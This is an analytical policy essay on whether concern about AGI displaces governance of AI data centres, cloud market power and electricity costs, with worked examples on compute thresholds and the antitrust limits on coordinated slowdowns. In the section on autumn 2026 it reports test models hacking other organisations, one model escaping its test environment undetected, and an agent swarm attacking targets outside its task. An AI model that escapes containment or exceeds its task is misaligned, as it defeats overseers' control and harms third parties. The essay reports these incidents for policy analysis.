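Anthropic and OpenAI still spend fairly little on lobbying. Over one recent year they spent $6 million between them, compared with $26 million for Meta and $16.5 million for Google, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. But their spending is growing fast. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* figures, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled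 its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. The companies were trying to limit regulation and to influence rules on both data centres and advanced models. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Far more money went into the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups, including super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. The two largest networks were Leading the Future, largely funded by executives and investors linked to OpenAI, and Public First, which is on the other side of the safety debate. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for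 or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Both spending figures come from an analysis by *The Intercept*, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Bores lost, but said the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI". Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The groups could make AI regulation a campaign issue but not reliably decide who won.

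### Where the money would have gone otherwise

These sums reduce funding for infrastructure governance only if some of the money would otherwise have gone there. The companies' money almost certainly would not have, because neither the developers that rent data centres nor the cloud providers that own them have much reason to fund a campaign for stricter controls.

Safety philanthropy is harder to judge, because even a small diversion could matter to a small field. If 1% of the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety would otherwise have gone to work on cloud competition, that work lost about $3.4 million, more than the $2.4 million total of the Ford Foundation's two grants of August 2023. There is no direct evidence that the diverted share is as high as 1%, or that it is zero.

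Foundations such as Ford are more plausible donors to infrastructure work, because they already fund research on corporate power and social harm. There, a project on data-centre ownership may compete most closely with one on biased algorithms. If so, more concern about AGI might not change which project they fund.

Fellowships add staff because an outside funder pays the salary, so the office does not have to give up an energy adviser. But they also make some subjects cheaper to work on than others. A senator who can get an AI specialist for free but would have to pay for a competition lawyer may do more work on model testing. A funder could correct this by also paying for lawyers and energy economists.

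Industry competes more directly for people who understand infrastructure. Rich Glick, a former chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity markets, now runs a consulting firm. Tanglis and O'Grady report that the firm represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions at PJM, which operates the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the coalition. Another former commissioner is a partner in a consulting firm that promotes data centres. Towns and consumer groups that need this expertise have to compete with what the data-centre industry can pay.

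Researchers could test the fellowships' effect by comparing offices that took a fellow with similar offices that applied but did not get one. If fellows crowd out infrastructure work, offices with a fellow should afterwards introduce fewer bills and ask fewer questions about cloud competition or electricity costs than the others. If fellows add capacity, their offices should do more on AI safety and no less on those subjects.

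## What happened to infrastructure rules as attention to AGI rose

Attention to AGI rose sharply at least three times between 2023 and 2026. The first surge ran from the open letters of spring 2023 to Britain's AI summit that November, the second came in 2025, and the third and largest came in September 2026. If attention to AGI crowds out infrastructure governance, action on siting, costs and market power should have slowed during these surges or soon after.

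This test is rough because it covers only three surges, some rules take years to write, and companies were building so many data centres that governments would probably have acted more often anyway.

| Period | Attention to AGI | Siting and costs | Market power | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause letter, extinction statement, Bletchley Park summit | An Ohio utility stops accepting new data centres | Britain opens a cloud inquiry; the EU adopts rules on switching cloud provider | President Biden's order on AI |
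| 2024 | California's bill on catastrophic risks | The Ohio utility proposes special rates for data centres | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studies AI partnerships | California's governor vetoes the bill |
| 2025 | *AI 2027*, Stargate | Three states adopt rules for large electricity users; President Trump speeds up permits | The FTC's staff report; Britain's inquiry ends; the EU opens cloud investigations | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws; Trump orders a legal campaign against them |
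| August to November 2026 | Hacking by AI models, new warnings, the White House accord | Voters favour limits in 40 of 41 local contests | Absent from the accord and the ballot measures | AI companies promise to police themselves |

Governments kept acting on AI infrastructure through every surge in attention to AGI, and in 2023 and 2025 this included action on market power. The 2023 work on cloud services had begun before the pause letter, so it shows only that talk of AGI didn't stop work already under way. The FTC's study is better evidence that regulators could still start new work, because the agency launched it in January 2024, after ten months of warnings about AGI.

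### Reasons given for building faster

Critics argue that companies and governments use the promise of AGI to justify building quickly and regulating lightly. Among the main American documents from 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) mentions AGI most plainly. It describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. But OpenAI and its partner SoftBank give other reasons first: American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, "re-industrialization" and national security. They look forward to developing "AI—and in particular AGI—for the benefit of all of humanity" only near the end.

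Fortune (2025) pointed out the next day that there was no agreed definition of AGI and no guarantee of a return on the money. Without a definition, nobody could check whether reaching AGI required $500 billion of infrastructure. OpenAI later wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that the communities that help build the data centres "should share in the upside". By then, the company presumably had to respond to local opposition.

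The Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It justifies haste on the grounds that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan contrasts America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapid expansion of its grid, and concludes that the country has to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" and "Build, Baby, Build!"

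The plan's siting recommendations include faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres, and new exemptions from environmental review for work that doesn't normally have a significant effect. The plan also tells agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI regulations might make the money less effective, but says Washington should not interfere with states' "prudent laws".

The plan also affects market power. It calls for a review of every FTC investigation begun under President Biden, to make sure none rests on a theory that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC enforces both competition and consumer law, so the review could weaken a case against a cloud company, although the plan doesn't name one.

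The White House's plan acknowledges one problem with the cloud market: buying a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with a hyperscaler, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. It proposes a financial market in which people could buy computing power for immediate or future use, much as they buy oil or wheat. This might make it easier to buy in small amounts, but the same companies would still own the chips. The plan uses the term "near-monopolies" only for those that America and its allies hold in chipmaking, which it treats as an advantage to protect.

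The same month, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that gives its reasons as "national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership", again without mentioning AGI. It covers, among others, AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity. The order offers these projects loans, grants and tax incentives, and makes it easier for them to accept such support without an environmental review. Federal support can require a review if it gives the government substantial control over a project. Under the order, agencies must presume that support covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government that control. A developer could therefore take $400 million in federal loans towards a $1 billion data centre without the loans triggering a review, unless an agency rebutted the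 presumption.

The order also revoked one that Biden had signed six months earlier. Biden's order had also offered federal land for AI data centres, but it required developers to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and supply enough clean power to match their needs. This is one of the clearest cases of a federal rule on AI infrastructure being revoked, and the stated reason was American technological leadership.

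Attempts at pre-emption, or overriding state rules with federal law or policy, relied on the same reasoning. After the Senate voted down a ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, Trump signed an order in December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It aimed to sustain America's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to override them. Although the administration wanted to build as fast as possible, the order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits. States therefore kept much of their power over where data centres are built.

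These documents are better evidence that rivalry with China displaces infrastructure rules than that AGI does. They don't use the word "AGI", but the AI Now Institute's argument about promised benefits still applies to them. The White House promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", and benefits that large can make a town's objection to a data centre look trivial, whatever the technology is called. The documents give much less support to the claim that AGI timelines are to blame, because neither the plan nor the permitting order depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

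### Inquiries into the cloud market

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, days before Trump took office, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the developers had agreed to spend much of it on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change provider, reduce other developers' access to computing power and skilled people, and give the cloud companies information that their rivals lacked. The study was for fact-finding, so it imposed no duties on the companies.

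Britain's cloud inquiry began during the first surge of concern about AGI. On 5 October 2023 Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked the Competition and Markets Authority to investigate cloud services. Less than four weeks later, the government hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The investigation continued after the summit and ended in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud services and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It also found that fees for moving data out of a cloud, and the way Microsoft licensed its software, harmed competition.

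This is what Jones and Baumgartner would expect, since specialised agencies can work on different subjects in parallel. But the inquiry ended by recommending further investigations under newer powers, almost three years after Ofcom began studying the market. The slow pace probably had little to do with a safety summit. The government was pressing regulators to support economic growth, and in January 2025 it had replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. This political pressure seems more likely than fear of extinction to have made the authority cautious about large technology companies.

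The European Union went further. In November 2023, while still negotiating the AI Act, it approved the Data Act, which requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to leave and bans switching charges from January 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter duties that the Digital Markets Act places on dominant platforms.

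Between 2023 and 2025, regulators paid sustained attention to the market power of cloud companies while politicians and journalists talked about AGI. By the end of 2025, this attention had produced reports, investigations and a European law on switching cloud providers, but it had not changed who owned the infrastructure. Critics can reasonably call this a weak result for such a fast-growing industry. To blame attention to AGI, they would have to explain why Europe, which was also debating catastrophic risks, did more about cloud services than the United States did.

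### Who pays for the electricity

State electricity regulators have more directly changed the terms on which data centres operate. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio because its power lines couldn't supply all of them. It proposed special terms for them in May 2024, and the state's utility commission approved a version in July 2025.

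Under these terms, a large new data centre has to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 60 still pays for 85, so the utility can recover more of what it spent to serve the company without charging households. The rule also discourages companies from reserving power for data centres they may never build.

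Oregon and Texas passed laws on large electricity users in June 2025. Oregon told its regulator to put very large users in a separate class, so that other customers would not pay for equipment built to serve them. Texas set conditions for connecting large users to the grid and made it possible to cut their power in an emergency. Both states were dealing with requests for more electricity than their grids could easily provide. *AI 2027* appeared the same year, but there is no reason to think that talk of AGI helped the laws pass.

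In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, water use and emissions. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, for reasons closer to the dispute over ownership. He wanted democracy to have time to catch up with the technology, and its benefits to reach more than the very rich. In an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban in their state (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

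### The alarm of autumn 2026

The third surge in attention began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had hacked other organisations. One OpenAI model reportedly escaped its test environment, went undetected on the internet for days and attacked another company. In September, a researcher resigned publicly from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some of the attention went to the security failures, which would have been news even if nobody had believed in AGI, so this surge is a poor test of the effect of AGI forecasts alone.

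Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote at the end of that month that safety concerns had "completely hijacked popular discourse and policy conversations about AI". By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter. Sinha argues that misleading language about AI, including the metaphors in warnings about superintelligence, misdirects public concern and derails attempts to regulate AI. But Sinha doesn't compare how much attention safety and other subjects received, and "completely" is too strong. The essay opens with Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", so rivalry between countries was also prominent.

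Calls for Congress to act on safety had started earlier. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath about the hacking incidents (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They also warned in their letter that AI could put millions of Americans out of work, but did not mention data centres, electricity bills or market power.

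That omission is some evidence for the critics, because a committee has limited days for hearings and these members wanted to use some of them on incidents and jobs. But Casar and colleagues also complain that Congress had "completely failed" to respond to the threats from AI. If they were right, Congress was giving time to neither safety nor infrastructure, so safety was competing with infrastructure for time more than taking time from it.

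Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the testing order Trump postponed in May and signed in June asked for only 30 days' early access to models for the government and some operators of critical infrastructure. The government kept its framework for reviewing the models confidential, and on 9 September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Concern about advanced AI had given the government a larger role, but the public could not see how officials were using that role.

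On 29 September the heads of several AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
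2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord describes how a company should monitor its models, but it doesn't cover the companies that rent it the computers. None of its four layers deals with where companies build data centres, who pays for their electricity or how much of the cloud market they control. The list of signatories reflects the same focus on models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not. Those three are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

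Trump's voluntary AI safety pact doesn't show that safety took the place of an agreement on infrastructure. He had spent more than a year trying to get data centres built faster, and he used the occasion to defend them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he promised the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" and said communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Without the hacking incidents, there would probably have been no meeting at all, even about electricity bills or cloud competition.

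Safety advocates did not get much from the accord either. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and TechSpot found no penalty for breaking it and no duty to publish an auditor's findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the failures, and reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Binding rules on both safety and infrastructure were scarce, which again fits a government reluctant to slow the industry down. If attention to AGI had crowded out infrastructure in Washington, safety rules should have done well while infrastructure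 rules failed.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". This will complicate later research on crowding out, because mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will increase suddenly after September 2026, many of them in documents about ordinary software.

### Forty-one local votes

Public concern stayed high in October. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, reports that researchers used AI tools to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the web, and that campaigners held nationwide walkouts to "Freeze AI". On 3 November, five weeks after the accord, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in all but one, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

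| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
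| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour of data centres | 7 | Rejected |
| Permission to build data centres on particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for certain developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

The measures dealt with siting, money and who makes the decisions. For example, Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. None of the measures dealt with the ownership of chips or the market power of cloud companies. Some could even help the largest owners, because a ban on new construction makes existing data centres more valuable.

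Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development. The places that voted were not a random sample, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people mostly organise petitions where feeling is already strong. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding, including all seven in Illinois.

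Voters gave mainly local reasons. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, land use, noise, and pressure on the grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds energy bills, local control and AI's effect on the economy. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. Extinction is not a main reason in any of these accounts.

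The votes are good evidence that a month of alarm about advanced AI did not make people in these towns stop caring about data centres, but weaker evidence about whether it had any effect at all. Campaigners have to qualify a measure well before election day, so they must have done most of that work before the September surge. If the alarm discouraged people from starting new campaigns, the effect would not appear until later elections. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures held earlier in 2026, so the November results could not have revealed a boost from fear of AGI either.

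Concerns about advanced AI and about its infrastructure may sometimes overlap. During the October walkouts, people protested at a Memphis city council meeting. Black-led groups in Memphis challenged pollution from Elon Musk's AI data centre, and Mahoney traces much of the national opposition to that fight. One protest isn't enough to show how often campaigners combine the two causes, but it suggests that people who want to stop advanced AI may see local government as a place to do it.

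Data centres also featured in larger contests. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, made them central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". But Brown might have won without the issue, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that day. Bonatesta counts a net gain of at least 262 seats in state legislatures.

### Why siting gained more than market power

By November 2026, the siting of data centres had become an election issue, while the cloud market had not. If attention to AGI were the main cause of neglect, it should have held back both issues. A critic could reply, following Jones and Baumgartner, that AGI displaces only issues that need national politicians' time, so a town could ban data centres while Congress did nothing about cloud competition. But the difference also has several explanations that do not involve AGI.

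Concern about where data centres are built would probably grow faster than concern about cloud providers' market power, even if newspapers gave the two equal space. People can see and hear a data centre, and they get an electricity bill every month, but few ever buy cloud services directly. If Amazon charges a hospital too much to move its records to another provider, patients may get a slightly higher bill that doesn't mention Amazon.

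Another difference is that a resident who objects to a data centre can collect signatures for a local vote, which may take place within months, whereas nobody can put a merger or a cloud contract on a town ballot. Someone who worries about the power of technology companies may therefore vote against a data centre because that is the only vote on offer, and the result will count as opposition to the site. We can't tell from the 41 measures how many voters had that motive.

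Another reason is that as companies spent more, they proposed data centres in more places, and each proposal gave another community a siting decision to make. Market power creates fewer occasions for a decision. The cloud providers' combined market share hardly changed in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though the market grew by more than half, so there was no sudden event to start a campaign.

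Finally, governments chose different policies. The European Union and Britain kept investigating cloud companies through two surges of concern about AGI. In the United States, the FTC finished its study just before a new administration took office, and that administration wanted fewer burdens on AI companies. The change of government explains the timing better than attention to AGI does, since the plan that put pressure on the FTC never mentions AGI.

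A modest crowding-out effect remains possible. The accord took up some of the time of the president, his advisers and industry leaders, and a national debate about rogue models may have made it harder to interest them in cloud contracts. To show this, a critic would need to find a competition bill or investigation that was progressing before the summer of 2026 and lost priority afterwards, while similar work that did not depend on the same officials continued.

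## Where the two agendas need the same rules and where they conflict

Lawmakers who give AGI and market power equal time could still disagree about what to pass, because the two agendas have different aims. One is to keep anyone from building or releasing a dangerous AI system, and the other is to stop a few companies from controlling the computing power that everyone else needs. Several proposed rules would affect both aims. Reporting duties could serve both with little downside, while antitrust exemptions bring them into the sharpest conflict.

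### Reporting duties

A reporting duty makes companies tell the government what computing capacity they have or who is using it. Under President Biden's 2023 order, owners of very large computer clusters had to report the clusters' location and total capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The order also led the Commerce Department to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. President Trump revoked the order before that proposal became a rule.

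A list of large computing clusters would help a government find out who is training a powerful model and would let it check a company's promise to slow down. A competition authority needs some of the same information. The public figures on who owns AI computing power are estimates, and the FTC took a year to study a few partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

Safety officials and competition lawyers need different details, though. A safety official mainly wants to know where the chips are and who is using a large number of them at once. A competition lawyer wants to know the price, the length of the contract, and whether the provider owns part of its customer. Companies already have all of this in their contracts, so adding it to the report would cost little.

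A badly designed rule could still increase the cloud companies' power. Google and Amazon rent computing power to Anthropic and also compete with it, so if they had to monitor their customers' training, they could learn a lot about a rival. Customers could avoid this by reporting sensitive details directly to the government.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as ways to hold China back. Better knowledge of where exported chips go would help with that, but a regulator would learn little from it about who dominates the American cloud market.

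### Compute thresholds: a worked example

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets one at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply. But training computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation.

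SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A statement of Anthropic's position in The Code/X Archive cites that limit as evidence that the company favours rules that slow large developers and help smaller ones. A smaller developer that crosses the compute threshold still has to publish a report on its model and disclose serious safety incidents, so the statement overstates the exemption when it says the law completely exempts companies below the limit.

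Suppose a law has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and no revenue limit. Every developer above the threshold has to spend $10 million a year on testing, auditors and lawyers, and wait 30 days before releasing a new model. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. The table compares three imaginary companies. The large developer keeps selling its older models during the wait and expects the new one to add $5 billion a year. The challenger has no other product.

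| | Large developer | Challenger | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ | Just above 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Testing, auditors and lawyers | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Revenue lost during the wait | $411 million | $16 million | None |
| Total, as a share of revenue | 0.8% | 13% | None |

The challenger loses about a sixteenth as much money as the large developer, but that is about 16 times as large a share of its revenue. The start-up pays nothing until it tries to catch up. A threshold therefore entrenches incumbents when a company has to cross it to compete with them and the costs are much the same for everyone above it. A fixed threshold makes this worse. If the price of computation halved every two years, crossing the threshold would cost only about $17 million after six years, so the rule would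 cover many more small companies.

Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remove the challenger's burden. But the challenger's model may be as dangerous as the large developer's, so the two aims conflict here. The government could reduce the conflict by paying for the tests and dealing with small developers first. With free tests and a five-day wait, the challenger would lose about $2.7 million, or 1.4% of its revenue, and its model would still go through the same tests.

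The $140 million for computing power is more than five times what the original rule costs the challenger. Cheaper access to computing power could therefore help the challenger more than an exemption would, but a compute threshold does not make access cheaper.

### Licensing and early access for the government

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model. Early access is weaker, because officials can test the model but can't necessarily stop its release. Trump's June 2026 testing order, Executive Order 14409, made early access voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made early access mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on officials'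 discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

Government actions soon cast doubt on whether the framework was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

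To someone worried about AGI, the June directive showed that the government could hold back a powerful model within days. But secret criteria make it impossible to judge whether officials are holding back the right models. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) saw the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system.

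The effect on market power is less obvious. A company with lobbyists in Washington can find out what officials expect, while a start-up may not even know that its model is covered. Yet the directive hit one of the largest developers, so the system favours whichever companies officials trust at the time, not simply incumbents. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry even missed Biden-style regulation.

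Licensing would be hardest on open models. A developer can't recall the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once others have downloaded them, which is a reason to check open models before release. But open models also give customers an alternative to the largest companies. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it's unclear whether weights count as speech. In American law, such protections usually include a quick decision and access to a court. A small developer with one product would benefit most from both.

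Amodei wants mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes much the same accusation, saying that Amodei wants the government to require what Anthropic already does.

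Karpf also criticises Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at AI companies. If the evaluators earn as much as the companies' engineers, the money will probably come from people invested in the companies' success. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective only because the government requires banks to accept them. Amodei did ask governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, but a legal requirement wouldn't solve the problem of pay. The government could employ the evaluators and charge companies a fee proportional to revenue, which would make the evaluators more independent and put less of the cost on small developers.

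### Permission to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his September call to slow AI progress: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

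The case for coordination is that a company that slows down alone loses its lead without making the world much safer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares this to other collective action problems, where everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to defect. Felstead notes that no company paused after the 2023 letter calling for a pause, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

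American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay new models. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test called the "rule of reason". But they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without hearing any justification, and an agreement to delay new models looks like one of these. Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the society's ban on competitive bidding was justified because such bidding would endanger the public.

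Felstead explains that the antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test can still stop another's work. Firm commitments and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A company that loses in court can owe three times the damage it caused.

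Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei within about a day, and a lawsuit soon followed. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI, potentially harming paying subscribers. Public statements of support are weak evidence of a secret pact, but the suit shows why a company's lawyers might advise silence.

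Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. An American waiver would therefore not protect the same companies in Europe.

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) replies in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that the companies want protection from competition. Customers can switch chatbots almost for free, so whenever one company releases a better model, its rivals have to spend more to keep up. He argues that the only escape is a pact not to compete, which would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese models that are only about four months behind. Fear of superintelligence could help the companies get permission for the pact and protection from Chinese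 competition.

Doctorow is right that a slowdown has commercial value, because each company could earn money from its current model for longer before paying for the next one. Amodei says coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Karpf, who is just as opposed to self-regulation, thinks Amodei is sincere.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on whom it covers. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and halves its speed while a follower keeps its pace. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the follower catches up in eight months. But if both have to halve their speed, the leader stays ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that counts concentrated power among the problems a slowdown would ease. That is plausible if followers can catch up, but a limit that also covers them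 could make the concentration worse.

US FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). After companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

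Most of the antitrust experts on the panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed narrower help in the form of agency guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

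Guidance could cover shared test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, which help safety and do little harm to competition. It would be less suitable for a limit on how fast companies may improve their products. Felstead argues that if Congress set that limit, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Legislators could also hear from challengers and customers before choosing the limit. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that includes speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also said that states should usually be free to go further and that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. Someone worried about market power has much less reason to object to this than to a private agreement, provided the limit doesn't stop smaller developers from catching up.

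Rivals also cooperate to build faster. Tully (2025), in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’*, reports a Yale expert's view that the data-centre project violates antitrust law. A regulator who examined only agreements to slow down would miss joint construction, which more directly affects who owns AI infrastructure.

### Public or shared computing power

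Governments can own computers, rent capacity for researchers, or help fund a facility that several institutions share. SB 53 combines safety duties for advanced models with a response to concentrated ownership, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

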